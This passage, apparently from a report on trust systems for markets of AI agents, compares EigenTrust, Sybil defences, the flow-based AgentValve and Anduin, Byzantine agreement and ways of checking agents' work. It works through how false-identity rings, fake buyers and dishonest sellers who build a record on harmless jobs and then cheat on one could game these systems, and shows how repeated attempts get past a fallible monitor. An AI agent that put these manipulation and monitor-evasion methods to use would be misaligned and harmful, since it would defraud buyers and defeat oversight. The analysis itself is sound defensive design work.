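Here t lists the agents' scores, which add up to 1. C is the table of shares cᵢⱼ, with one row for each rater, and C′ is its transpose, with rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying C′ by t adds up what each agent receives from all the others. The list p gives the trust each agent gets in advance. It also adds up to 1 and is zero for every agent that is not "pre-trusted". The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to p. An agent that has rated nobody positively is treated as trusting the pre-trusted agents.

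This is like an inspector moving from agent to agent. At each step, the inspector usually follows one of the current agent's recommendations, chosen at random in proportion to the shares, but with probability a returns to a pre-trusted agent. An agent's score is the fraction of time the inspector spends with it.

Take four honest agents that have hired one another for parts of larger jobs. Each cell gives the rating and then the share:

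| Rater | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | 4 → 0.5 | 4 → 0.5 | −2 → 0 |
| Agent 2 | 3 → 0.5 | – | 3 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Agent 3 | 10 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | – | 10 → 0.5 |
| Agent 4 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | – |

Let Agent 1 be the only pre-trusted agent, so p = (1, 0, 0, 0), and let a = 0.2. The formula becomes four equations:

t₁ = 0.8(0.5t₂ + 0.5t₃ + t₄) + 0.2

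t₂ = 0.8(0.5t₁)

t₃ = 0.8(0.5t₁ + 0.5t₂)

t₄ = 0.8(0.5t₃)

A computer solves them by starting with t = p and applying the formula repeatedly. After one round the scores are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0), after two they are (0.52, 0.08, 0.24, 0.16), and they settle at about (0.458, 0.183, 0.256, 0.103).

Agent 3 scores higher than Agent 2 because both Agent 1 and Agent 2 trust it. Agent 4 gets its whole score from Agent 3, and Agent 1's bad experience with Agent 4 is treated as if the two had never met. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information. They also point out that the scores are relative, so the best agent in a bad network can have a high score.

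### A ring of false identities

Now the owner of the 12 false identities joins. Each of the 12 rates the other 11 equally and nobody else, and none of the four honest agents has dealt with them. What happens next depends on p:

| | No ring, p on Agent 1 | Ring, p shared equally by all 16 | Ring, p on Agent 1 | Ring, p on Agent 1, Agent 4 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.458 | 0.092 | 0.458 | 0.380 |
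| Agent 2 | 0.183 | 0.049 | 0.183 | 0.152 |
| Agent 3 | 0.256 | 0.069 | 0.256 | 0.213 |
| Agent 4 | 0.103 | 0.040 | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| All 12 false identities | – | 0.750 | 0 | 0.170 |

If every identity gets an equal share of p, the ring ends up with 75 per cent of all trust. Each false identity scores 0.063, more than Agent 2 or Agent 4. A ring of n identities gets n/(n + 4) of the total, so the owner can increase the ring's share by adding more. Theorists have since proved that any useful score that treats all identities alike can be manipulated with false ones.

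If p is on Agent 1 alone, the 12 agents in the ring get no trust, however highly they rate one another. Trust then enters the network only at Agent 1, and no chain of good ratings leads from there to the ring.

In the last column, the ring has done a little honest work. One false identity did two small jobs well for Agent 4, which now splits its trust equally between that identity and Agent 1. The ring's total rises to 0.170, twice Agent 4's own score, because trust that enters the ring circulates among its 12 members and only a fifth of it returns to Agent 1 each round. A ring of 12,000 would have the same total. But if the other false identities give all their praise to the one that did the work, it alone scores 0.095, more than Agent 4.

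With a = 0 there would be no return to Agent 1, and the ring would eventually absorb all the trust in the network. A larger a drains the ring faster, but it also makes the scores depend more on p and less on the agents' work.

The method therefore depends on choosing p well. If half of p went to a false identity by mistake, the ring would have half of all trust without any real customers. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted agents essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers and first users.

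In EigenTrust, several other agents calculate each agent's score, so the network doesn't need a host to do it. A formula that nobody can steer assigns these agents, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network of 63 good members, three of them pre-trusted, and added dishonest members until they made up as much as 70 per cent of the network. When the dishonest members acted separately and always sent fake files, only about 10 per cent of downloads were fake. About half of those would have occurred anyway, because good members sometimes shared a bad file by accident.

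These figures assume that the scores are calculated correctly. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a group with more than 40 per cent of the network could sway the votes, and an attacker could easily reach that share by creating false identities. Their simulated users could also spot a fake file right after downloading it, whereas people who buy forecasts can't immediately tell whether they are good, so bad sellers could collect good ratings for months.

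When everyone in the simulation chose the highest-scoring member, one member eventually served almost every request it could answer. Kamvar and colleagues had members choose at random instead, in proportion to the scores, with a 10 per cent chance of trying someone with a score of zero. They also suggest that each member combine the network's scores with its own ratings, so that it can avoid a member that treated it badly even if everyone else is satisfied.

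## The case for trust built from each agent's own dealings

EigenTrust gives each agent one score, the same for every buyer. Supporters of personal trust would drop that score and have each buyer start from the parties it has dealt with, then work outwards to the parties those have dealt with. Agent 7 could then rank high with the furniture retailer and have no standing with a hospital that shares none of the retailer's contacts. The 12 agents that praise one another would gain nothing with either buyer until someone in that buyer's circle had dealt with them. The approach also falls outside the proof that false identities can manipulate any useful score that treats all identities alike, because each buyer treats its own contacts differently from everyone else.

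### Many accounts, few friends

In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) tried to stop Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false accounts, without relying on a central authority. They described such an authority as a single point of failure that many users might not trust. They started from a map of which people trust each other. An attacker can create accounts quickly but has to persuade real people, one by one, to vouch for them. So only a few links, which Yu and colleagues call attack edges, join the false accounts to the honest part of the network, however many false accounts there are.

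In SybilGuard, every account sends a route through the network from friend to friend. Each account along the way forwards routes by a fixed rule, so routes that arrive from one friend always leave towards the same other friend. To judge a stranger, a user checks whether the stranger's route crosses their own. The routes of two honest accounts will very probably cross if they are long enough (about 2,000 steps in a network of a million accounts). A false account's route can reach the honest part of the network only over an attack edge, which is a link between a false account and an honest one. Because of the fixed rule, all routes that enter over the same attack edge then follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. This limits the number of false accounts that can get in to about 2,000 per attack edge.

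*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced the number of false accounts accepted per friendship between an attacker and an honest user to about 10, by using many short routes instead of one long one. An attacker would then need nearly 100,000 such friendships before its false accounts outnumbered a million honest ones, compared with about 500 under SybilGuard.

Both systems assume that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", meaning that someone who moves from friend to friend at random could soon be almost anywhere in it, regardless of where they started. The assumption fails if honest users form two groups with few links between them, because that person would tend to stay in one group. Yu and colleagues examined three real networks, the largest with nearly a million members, and concluded that 10 to 20 steps were enough.

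In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared four defences, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, and found that all four in effect pick out the cluster of accounts around the user who is judging. Honest people outside that cluster look much like false accounts. In one test, 512 honest accounts formed two groups with very few links between them, and 40 links joined them to 256 false accounts. The defences did little better than chance at telling a false account from an honest one. Across eight real networks, accuracy tended to be lower in the more clustered networks, with a correlation of −0.81.

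Attackers can also choose whom to befriend. On a Facebook network of graduate students, Viswanath and colleagues let the attacker place its links close to the user judging the other accounts, and the defences began to rank false accounts above honest ones. They also questioned whether links are hard to get, since some people accept friend requests from anyone.

A market of agents would probably be clustered too. Furniture retailers' agents would deal with the same few suppliers and hauliers, and an honest forecaster that has only worked for hospitals could look to them like part of a ring of false accounts. Viswanath and colleagues suggested that designers limit what anyone can gain from false accounts instead of trying to identify them.

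### Flows and cuts

A designer can set such a limit by giving every link a capacity, measured in money. In the resulting trust graph, a link from A to B with a capacity of $10 means that A is willing to risk $10 with B. Trust can also pass along a chain of links, but no chain can carry more than the smallest capacity in it.

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent trusts a warehouse's agent for $30 and a haulier's agent for $8. Each trusts Agent 12 for $10, and no other honest agent trusts anyone in Agent 12's ring. The purchasing agent can send $10 of trust through the warehouse's agent and $8 through the haulier's, so its maximum flow to Agent 12 is $18.

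A cut is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from one side to the other. Removing the arrows from the warehouse to Agent 12 ($10) and from the retailer to the haulier ($8) separates the purchasing agent from Agent 12. Their capacities add up to $18, the same as the maximum flow, because the maximum flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut.

Another cut limits the total that all honest agents together can have at risk. It consists of the two arrows from the warehouse and the haulier to Agent 12, which have a total capacity of $20. Every path from an honest agent into the ring uses one of these arrows, so the limit stays at $20 whether the ring's owner runs 4 identities or 10,000, even if they trust one another for $1,000 each. To raise it, the owner has to persuade an honest agent to extend more trust.

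*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) applied this to online marketplaces such as eBay, where one fraudster had used 260 accounts to steal more than $717,000. Bazaar links two users when they complete a successful sale, and the link's capacity is the total value of their successful sales. Before a new purchase, the marketplace calculates the maximum flow between buyer and seller, and flags the sale if the price exceeds this flow. A user can therefore defraud others only up to the value of their honest business together.

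Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of feedback from eBay's British site, covering almost nine million purchases. Bazaar wrongly flagged between 1 and 5 per cent of good sales, depending on the type of goods, but this test left out anyone with fewer than five transactions. They also estimated that Bazaar would have flagged £164,791 worth of sales that ended in negative feedback, 36 per cent of all such sales. This estimate is rough because they compared each seller's totals of good and bad sales instead of replaying the sales in order.

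Bazaar still relies on the marketplace's operator to keep the whole graph and do all the calculations. Post and colleagues left a decentralised version as an open problem.

### AgentValve and the reserved path

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) replaces the operator with a smart contract. The system determines whether an agent's payment to a stranger may go through. The first trust links come from "TrustRoots", a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and newcomers can buy a small amount of trust from them.

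Suppose the purchasing agent wants to pay Agent 7 $5. It trusts the haulier's agent for $12, and the haulier's agent trusts Agent 7 for $8. The purchasing agent first has to find a path with enough capacity. Searching a large graph on a blockchain would cost too much, because every computer in the network repeats the work, so the purchasing agent searches on its own machine or asks a search service. The contract only checks the path it receives, so a dishonest search service can waste the purchasing agent's time but cannot get an invalid payment accepted.

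If the path is good, the contract pays Agent 7 and reserves $5 on both arrows in a single step. Nobody else can use that $5 of trust until the purchasing agent gives feedback:

| | Retailer → haulier | Haulier → Agent 7 | Retailer → Agent 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before payment | $12 | $8 | none |
| Awaiting feedback | $7 free, $5 reserved | $3 free, $5 reserved | none |
| After positive feedback | $12 | $8 | $5 |
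| After neutral feedback, or none by the deadline | $12 | $8 | none |
| After negative feedback | $7 | $3 | none |

If the purchase goes well, the retailer has its own arrow to Agent 7 and can buy again without relying on the haulier. If it goes badly, the retailer trusts both Agent 7 and the haulier less. It doesn't get its money back, because it paid Agent 7 the $5 at the start.

The reservation prevents a fraud that Bazaar's designers had seen on eBay, where a seller builds up a good record and then takes a large number of orders before anyone has time to complain. If the arrows into a dishonest group have a total capacity of $20 and buyers have $15 in unresolved payments there, the contract will let through only $5 more. Zhang and colleagues prove that at any moment

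money at risk with dishonest agents ≤ total capacity of the arrows from honest to dishonest agents.

The same rules give a dishonest buyer a weapon. It can make purchases along paths that run through honest agents, complain every time, and so destroy the trust those agents have in one another. AgentValve makes this expensive in two ways. A path from a dishonest buyer into the honest part of the network needs an arrow from a dishonest agent to an honest one, and the buyer can create such an arrow only by paying an honest seller and giving positive feedback. Each complaint then uses up that arrow along with the others on the path. If no path may have more than H arrows,

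honest capacity destroyed ≤ (H − 1) × money that dishonest agents have paid to honest ones.

If paths are limited to six arrows, an attacker who has spent $100 with honest sellers can destroy at most $500 of trust. Zhang and colleagues note that a closer count lowers this limit to $400. On a graph of real payments, the average damage never exceeded 3.6 times the attacker's spending, because some honest arrow further along the path was usually too small to carry more. But the formula counts gross payments, so an attacker who gets a refund from an honest seller recovers the money and keeps the arrow.

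### Half the payments refused

Zhang and colleagues compared AgentValve with two simple rules. One counts good reviews, and the other adds up the value of well-reviewed sales. They set all three to allow the same risk with one false identity. With 10,000 false identities, the simple rules allowed 10,000 times as much risk, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same. The proof already guaranteed that result, so the test mainly shows that the program works as designed.

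To test whether honest payments would get through, Zhang and colleagues built a trust graph from about six months of Ethereum payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents. They generously treated every payment as a satisfied purchase. The graph had 1,055 owners, and an arrow typically carried about $12. Fewer than 2 per cent of possible buyer-seller pairs had a path between them. Even among connected pairs, only half of 100 trial payments went through with up to eight paths of ten arrows each. At that rate, AgentValve would accept fewer than one in a hundred payments between randomly chosen owners.

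The graph was also fragile. Removing its most important arrow disconnected 12 per cent of the pairs that had a path, and removing the top 50 disconnected half of them. A network without a host can therefore still depend heavily on a few well-placed participants.

All the trial payments went through in an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six directed links each. Zhang and colleagues expect real markets to become denser as they grow. They may be right, but their network spreads its links evenly, whereas real trade often runs through a few large firms.

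Fees on Ethereum are also far too high for most of what agents buy today, because the median x402 payment is one cent. A payment along a single direct arrow costs between $0.04 and $0.21, about three times as much as an ordinary transfer. This is the most common case, since 87 per cent of the payments in the real data went to someone the buyer had already paid. A payment split over eight separate paths of eight arrows would cost roughly $0.70 to $3.40, and feedback costs extra. These fees hardly matter for a $500 forecast, and running the contract on a cheaper blockchain would lower them.

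### Anduin and the customers two sellers share

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) avoids the extra fees by using payments that agents have already made. Buyers don't have to give feedback or change how they pay. The system only ranks sellers, and the agent decides whether to buy.

They collected 66 million x402 payments, worth only $6.1 million in total, made over 157 days by about 163,000 buyers to 50,000 providers. Their graph links each buyer to the providers it has paid. To rate a provider that is new to it, an agent looks for three-link routes that go from itself to a provider it already pays, then to another customer of that provider, and then to the new provider.

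Suppose the purchasing agent has paid a weather-data service $4. Two other buyers also use that service. Buyer X has paid it $8 and has paid Agent 7 $8. Buyer Y has paid each of them $1. Anduin has three rules for turning this into a score for Agent 7:

- **Maximum flow** gives 4. The purchasing agent's own $4 limits everything that passes through the weather service, however many other customers agree.
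- **Summed flow** gives 5. Each of the other buyers gets a separate copy of the $4, so X contributes 4 and Y contributes 1.
- **Amplified flow** gives 8. There are again two copies of the $4, but X and Y share the total of $8, and X can use whatever Y doesn't need.

The looser rules exist because maximum flow ranks providers poorly. It left 78 per cent of buyers with several providers tied, since many providers reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending.

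To measure accuracy, Ramji and colleagues calculated scores from 90 days of payments and checked which new provider each buyer paid in the following month. Amplified flow ranked that provider first for 23.6 per cent of buyers, out of an average of 381 candidates. Ranking providers by their number of customers did so for only 3.7 per cent. But collaborative filtering, the standard method behind "customers who bought this also bought" lists, did so for 23.2 per cent just by counting the customers that two providers share. That is a difference of about three of the 813 buyers in the test, so Anduin's advantage must come from its resistance to manipulation.

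There it does much better. An attacker can fool collaborative filtering with false buyers that each make one tiny payment to a provider the victim uses. Under all three of Anduin's rules, an attacker who spends $100 with the victim's known providers can get a score of at most 100, whatever the number of false buyers. Ramji and colleagues calculated the minimum cost of reaching first place:

| Buyers targeted | Their total spending over 90 days | Cost under collaborative filtering | Cost under amplified flow |
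|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | $12,612 | $1.86 | $291 |
| The 10 largest | $22,981 | $14 | $4,138 |
| The 79 largest | $37,566 | $53 | $5,490 |
| All 813 | $41,331 | $358 | $8,259 |

Fooling every buyer costs 23 times as much under amplified flow, but $291 is still not much to pay for first place with a buyer that spends $12,612 in three months. The attacker would recover it if that buyer moved 3 per cent of its spending to the attacker. The $291 also buys real services that the attacker may be able to use. Anduin makes the attack more expensive but, unlike AgentValve, does not limit what the buyer can then lose.

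The test covers a small and unusual group. Of about 137,000 buyers in the 90-day data, fewer than 3,700 paid anyone in the next month, and only the 813 chose an established provider that was new to them. Anduin was written by employees of Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Circle would benefit if a history of such payments became the usual way to earn an agent's trust. The payments are public, however, so other researchers can repeat the calculations.

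### A known provider turns out to be dishonest

Ramji and colleagues assume that the attacker controls none of the providers the purchasing agent already uses. Suppose instead that the owner of Agent 12 also owns the weather service. The owner creates 100 fake buyers, and each pays $4 to the weather service and $4 to Agent 12. The owner gets all the money back except the fees on 200 payments, about $3.40 at the average rate in the study. Agent 12's score rises to 400 under both summed and amplified flow. It stays at 4 under maximum flow, which counts the purchasing agent's own $4 at most once but is also the rule that ranks providers worst.

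AgentValve copes better with a contact that turns bad, because its limit holds whichever agents are dishonest, as long as the TrustRoots stay honest. But the limit may be much higher once the contact has turned. If 200 buyers each trust the haulier's agent for $50 and someone hijacks it, those arrows alone put $10,000 at risk.

In 2012, Viswanath, Mondal and several of the same colleagues pointed out in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* that systems such as Bazaar still share SybilGuard's assumption that an attacker cannot get unlimited links to honest users. Among agents, a seller can earn such links just by doing cheap jobs well.

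### A payment is not a recommendation

Anduin counts every payment as a sign of approval. But x402 buyers pay before they receive anything, so a buyer that Agent 9 has cheated leaves the same record as a satisfied one. If Buyer X lost $8 to Agent 9, that payment would still count towards recommending Agent 9 to the retailer. The proof that manipulation is costly does not cover this case, because it assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider.

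The accuracy test shows only that Anduin can predict where buyers will spend money next, and those buyers may be choosing badly. In just over half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data, the buyer paid the provider only once. Some of those buyers needed the service once, and others may have been disappointed.

Repeat business is better evidence. When Ramji and colleagues counted the different days on which a buyer had paid a provider, amplified flow's success rate rose to 25.5 per cent, the highest in the study. Faking that record takes time as well as money. They left this version out of their cost comparison because they had no fair way to price the waiting.

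### Feedback that comes too soon

Bazaar and AgentValve rely on buyers to report honestly. Post and colleagues argue that buyers have good reason to, because a false complaint reduces the buyer's own links and so its ability to buy, while false praise creates a direct link to a seller that may cheat it again. The argument holds for buyers who plan to stay and can tell whether they got what they paid for.

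A retailer that buys a forecast can't tell whether it was good until next season. Suppose the arrows into a group of dishonest forecasters have a total capacity of $20, the deadline for feedback is 30 days and a bad forecast takes six months to show. If buyers give no feedback, the contract releases the $20 every month, and buyers can lose $120 before any of them notices.

The losses are larger if they are pleased with how professional the forecasts look, because positive feedback on $20 of purchases adds $20 of new arrows. The limit can then double to $40 in the second month and again to $80 in the third, and losses over six months could reach $1,260. AgentValve accepts each buyer's verdict only once, so the retailer can't correct its feedback afterwards, though it could on ERC-8004.

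Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to a single moment and not to total losses over time. They suggest different deadlines for different services. A six-month deadline would suit forecasts, but it would lock up honest sellers' capacity for six months after each sale. A malicious buyer could keep blocking a path by making a purchase, waiting for the deadline and then buying again.

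The limit also covers only the price of the service. If Agent 7 sells the retailer's sales records to a competitor, the contract cannot account for that harm. If a worthless $20 forecast leads the retailer to order 500 sofas that nobody wants, only the $20 counts towards the limit.

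## The case for checking work instead of rating agents

AgentValve limits what buyers can lose at any one time, but it still relies on them to judge whether a forecast was good. Yao and colleagues think trust scores are a poor basis for trust, because once a score decides who gets access, a dishonest owner can earn a high score on harmless jobs and then use it for a single damaging job.

The alternative is to make the network depend as little as possible on any agent's character. Its members can keep shared records by a method that works even if some of them lie. Buyers can check how an answer was produced, and software can restrict what each agent can do.

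### Agreement when some members lie

Suppose three computers, A, B and C, each keep a copy of a registry, and A announces that it has revoked Agent 9. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) sets two conditions. All honest computers must record the same thing, and if A is honest, they must record what A announced. A faulty computer may be Byzantine and tell different computers different things.

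Three members cannot meet both conditions if one of them is faulty. Suppose B hears "revoke" from A, but C tells B that A said "keep". B can't tell whether A or C is lying. Since A may be honest, B has to follow A, and C has to follow A for the same reason. If A is the liar, B revokes Agent 9 and C keeps it.

A fourth member, D, solves the problem. A sends its message to the other three, and each passes on what it received and records the majority version. If D lies, B still has "revoke" from both A and C. If A lies, B, C and D all get the same three reports, so they reach the same result.

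In general, n members can tolerate f faulty ones only if n is at least 3f + 1. Lamport and colleagues proved this by reducing larger groups to the case of three. If some method let 3f members tolerate f faults, three computers could run it by each simulating f members. One faulty computer would then count as f faulty members, so the three computers could tolerate one fault, which is impossible.

Digital signatures remove this limit if every message arrives within a known time, because B and C can show each other what A signed and catch the contradiction. Messages on the internet have no such time limit, so a member that doesn't answer may be faulty or just slow. The group therefore has to act on n − f answers, and f of those may come from faulty members. Any two sets of n − f members have at least n − 2f in common. This overlap is certain to include an honest member, who won't support two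 contradictory records, only if n − 2f is greater than f, which again gives n ≥ 3f + 1.

Castro and Liskov showed in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999) that this need not be slow. The file service they built, which several computers ran together over such a network, was only 3 per cent slower than an ordinary one.

A group of seven can tolerate two faults, and needs five votes for each decision. If each agent fails independently with a probability of 1 per cent, the probability that three or more fail is

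35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴ + 35 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99³ + … ≈ 0.000034,

or about 3.4 in 100,000. A single host with the same failure rate would fail about 300 times as often. The benefit shrinks quickly as the agents get worse. If each fails 10 per cent of the time, the group fails 2.6 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that agents fail independently. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Practical byzantine fault tolerance* list this assumption first. If all seven agents run on the same model and a flaw in it disables them all once in 1,000 times, the group fails about 30 times as often as the formula predicts. The members must also be separate parties. A group of 20 can tolerate six faults, so the person who owns 12 of the retailer's 20 agents could defeat it.

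Ordinary software should run these votes, because language models often fail to reach agreement by discussion. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 to settle on one of their starting numbers. No agent had a preferred number, and none was hostile. A simple rule, such as "take the lowest", would have settled it at once. But only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, and most of the rest reached the 50-round limit without one. The larger of the two models succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time and the smaller one 15.8 per cent. Warning the larger model that hostile agents might be present made it less successful, although there were none. Both models are small by current standards, so stronger ones may well do better.

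### A shared record and a right answer

Seven honest computers can agree that Agent 7 delivered a certain file on 3 March for $20. If the forecast in the file is wrong, all seven will still record it. Lamport and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They did not try to define a "bad plan", and they pointed out that a faulty input device can supply meaningless values, which every computer will then use.

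Voting on the answer itself is harder. When computers run the same program on the same input, any difference between their outputs is a sign of a fault. But two honest forecasters can disagree without either being faulty, and the majority may be wrong.

An agent that can check an answer for itself, however, doesn't have to follow the majority. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) describes tests on groups of seven language model agents, which often coped with more than the classical limit of two malicious members. On school mathematics problems, most arrangements coped with as many as six. This doesn't contradict the proof of the classical limit, because an agent can redo a calculation but has no independent way to find out what a second agent told a third.

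Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network, built by their company, in which agents judge one another's answers. Every agent answers the question. Each then compares randomly chosen pairs of the other agents' answers, picks the better one in each pair and writes a short explanation. The network gives each answer i a quality πᵢ, chosen to fit all these comparisons as well as possible under the rule

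probability that i beats j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

An answer of quality 3 should therefore beat one of quality 1 in three comparisons out of four. Agents with a better reputation have more influence on the result, and the answer with the highest quality wins.

Larin and colleagues tested 35 agents, built on three openly available models, on 198 graduate-level science questions. The ranking method got 85.9 per cent right, compared with 68.7 per cent for a majority vote among the same models. Another test question described a glove falling from a car on a bridge over a river. The majority answered that the glove had drifted downstream, but the ranking method favoured the correct answer, that it would still be on the bridge.

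Most of this gain came from comparing answers, not from rating agents. Accuracy fell by only 1.7 percentage points when Larin and colleagues removed the reputation weights, compared with 5.3 points when they stopped requiring agents to explain their choices and 10.1 points when they removed the random variation between agents' answers. Reputation mattered more when some agents were malicious. Accuracy stayed above 70 per cent when up to 30 per cent of agents were malicious.

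The method costs about 40 times as much as asking one model once, with 35 times for the answers and 5 times for the comparisons. It also takes at least two to five seconds longer. One leading model of the time, Grok 4, scored 87.7 per cent on its own.

Fortytwo also raises an agent's reputation for agreeing with the group, so an agent that is right when most others are wrong loses influence. An agent whose reputation falls too low has to pass new tests against a "ground truth verifier", which requires someone to already know the right answers, and nobody yet knows next season's furniture sales. The retailer would get the forecast that other models rated most convincing, which may not be the most accurate.

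### Three checks on how an answer was produced

The retailer may also want to know whether Agent 7 ran the model it advertised on the data it received. ERC-8004's Validation Registry can store the result of such a check but does not specify how to do it.

One method is to let others repeat the work. In optimistic machine learning, the seller risks a deposit, called a stake. The buyer can use the result immediately, but for a set period anyone may run the same model on the same input and challenge the result if they get a different one. Challengers also put down a stake, and lose it if the challenge is baseless.

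The stake has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a seller gains G by cheating and the chance of being caught is q, it expects to lose money when

q × stake > (1 − q) × G.

If a seller could save $20 by faking a forecast and had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, its stake would have to be more than $180 to make faking unprofitable on average.

A successful challenge shows that the seller didn't run the agreed computation. If no challenge comes, the buyer has to trust that at least one capable and honest checker looked. Checkers have little reason to keep looking if they never catch anyone. They also need the model and the input, so the retailer would have to show its sales records to more strangers. Because language models choose words partly at random, everyone has to use identical settings, or honest reruns will differ. Larin and colleagues put the total cost at 101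 times that of an ordinary run. This figure probably describes a disputed result, because an unchallenged one requires only the reruns that checkers choose to do.

Protected hardware avoids the reruns. Some processors have a sealed area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor takes a digital fingerprint of the program in the enclave and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This is called remote attestation, and it lets the purchasing agent check that Agent 7 is running a particular program before sending it any data. If Agent 7's owner replaces the program overnight, the fingerprint changes. The retailer could also insist on a program that deletes the sales records after use, which no reputation system can enforce.

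Somebody still has to read that program and confirm that it does what the seller claims. If the program queries a model on another company's computers, the attestation doesn't cover that model. Yao and colleagues say such hardware has low running costs, but buyers have to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer. In *Swarm Contract*, Yang (2024) warns that new flaws may keep appearing and cites a 2018 attack that extracted keys from Intel's enclaves.

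Yang proposes running each agent in its own enclave, preferably with a different cloud provider, and requiring signatures from a set number of agents for each payment. In Yang's example, the agents sell 10,000 identical digital collectibles. Each agent separately sorts the bids and sets the price at the 10,000th-highest bid, and the agents sign only if their results match. With three enclaves, an attacker who breaks into one can't move the money alone, but an attacker who breaks into two might. Yang did not test the design.

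With cryptographic proof, the buyer does not have to trust either checkers or chips. The seller publishes a fingerprint of its model, then turns the model's calculation into a list of equations and produces a proof that the published output satisfies them. The buyer can verify the proof without repeating the calculation or seeing the model. The proof shows that this model gave this output for this input, assuming that the cryptography is sound and the software translated the model into equations correctly.

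The difficulty is that these proofs take far more computation than running the model, about 10,000 times as much by Larin and colleagues' estimate. They also cite work from 2022 in which proving a single result from ResNet-50, a small image-recognition model, took more than 24 hours. Newer tools are probably faster, but the computation required still grows with the size of the model. For now, such proofs make sense mainly for small models and high-stakes decisions.

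None of these checks shows that the model forecasts well. The retailer has two years of sales records, so it can test this by giving each agent the first 18 months and asking for a forecast of the last six. One season isn't much evidence, but the retailer gets it before relying on any agent. A dishonest seller could use its best model for the test and a cheaper one for the paid job, but attestation or a proof could show whether the same model did both.

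### Making unsafe states unreachable

Yao and colleagues want to go further and design networks in which certain kinds of harm cannot happen. They distinguish "bolted-on" trust, which depends on monitoring for trouble, from "baked-in" trust, which comes from the system's rules.

Let S be the set of all states the network could be in, and S_safe the ones that count as safe. Let A be the set of actions an agent can take. A function δ gives the next state, δ(s, a), when an agent takes action a in state s. With bolted-on trust,

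next state = δ(s, a) if the monitor judges δ(s, a) to be safe, and s otherwise.

With baked-in trust,

δ(s, a) is in S_safe for every s in S_safe and every a in A.

A baked-in network that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe after each action, and so after any number of them. A bolted-on network relies on its monitor to catch dangerous actions. If the monitor misses 1 per cent of them and an attacker tries 100 times, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

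Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who asks an agent to find a person by their Social Security number. In the bolted-on version, a filter tries to spot the private details and remove them from the answer. In the baked-in version, the agent has no access to that field.

The distinction is less sharp than it looks in the formulas. A monitor that never made a mistake and that nobody could bypass would also satisfy the baked-in definition. Whether software can apply the rule without error matters more. It can do so for "Never pay an account that a person has not approved", which would stop the urgent request to wire $480,000 to a supplier's "updated" account, but not for "Never buy a misleading forecast".

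The main objection is that somebody must first specify the safe states. Yao and colleagues define S_safe as the states that satisfy the network's safety rules, but don't provide those rules. They acknowledge that it is hard to restrict agents whose possible actions are described in ordinary language rather than in a fixed list of commands. If the rules are too strict, the agents become less useful, and if they are too loose, the agents can reach dangerous states again.

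Another of their examples shows how hard it can be to write the specification. One agent adds anonymised medical records to a shared store, which is safe. A second agent adds a public list of voters with names and dates of birth. Together, the two datasets may reveal who the patients are, so whoever writes the rules has to foresee such combinations.

Agents with different owners may disagree about what is safe. The retailer wants Agent 7 to delete the sales records after the job, but Agent 7's owner may want to keep them in case of a dispute over the forecast. Whoever defines "safe" becomes a trust anchor for everyone, much like a host.

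Spending limits are easier to specify. Yao and colleagues describe a coding agent that keeps resubmitting the same faulty program with cosmetic changes, while a testing agent keeps rejecting it. If each exchange uses up part of a fixed budget, the loop has to end. The retailer can set such a limit by giving its purchasing agent a wallet that holds only $20.

Yao and colleagues expect monitors to more than double the time a task takes, while built-in rules would add almost no time. These are predictions, since they have not built such a network. The case for built-in rules is most convincing for payments, data access and computing budgets, where the rules can be exact.

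### Results that anyone can recompute

Rules also need someone to apply them fairly. The test that Kroehl proposes for hosts asks whether enough independent organisations rely on a host's rules, and the result counts only if five conditions hold at once:

- At least 31 days have passed since publication of the thresholds, without a valid veto.
- At least 101 organisations rely on the rules, after a filter has removed suspected false identities.
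- These organisations form at least four independent clusters.
- No organisation has more than 10 per cent of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than 33 per cent.

Software works out the clusters from who endorses whom, so an organisation can't just declare itself independent. Two organisations count as one cluster if the overlap between their endorsers is above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who invents 101 organisations that all endorse one another would probably pass the headcount but fail the cluster requirement.

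The host's published data has a fingerprint on a blockchain, so anyone can download the data, check that it hasn't changed and recalculate the answer. This would expose a host that miscalculated or lied about the result, but not records that the host invented or left out before publication. The five conditions also mostly measure how broad a host's support is, though Kroehl presents the test as a way to check that a host follows its own admission rules. They don't measure the quality of an agent's work.

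Kroehl says the calculation can run from start to finish on a test network, with lower thresholds such as 11 organisations instead of 101. In June 2026, one organisation still ran the company's registry, which had only dozens of agents. Nobody had tested its defences against false identities under a serious attack.

### Permissions that shrink as trust falls

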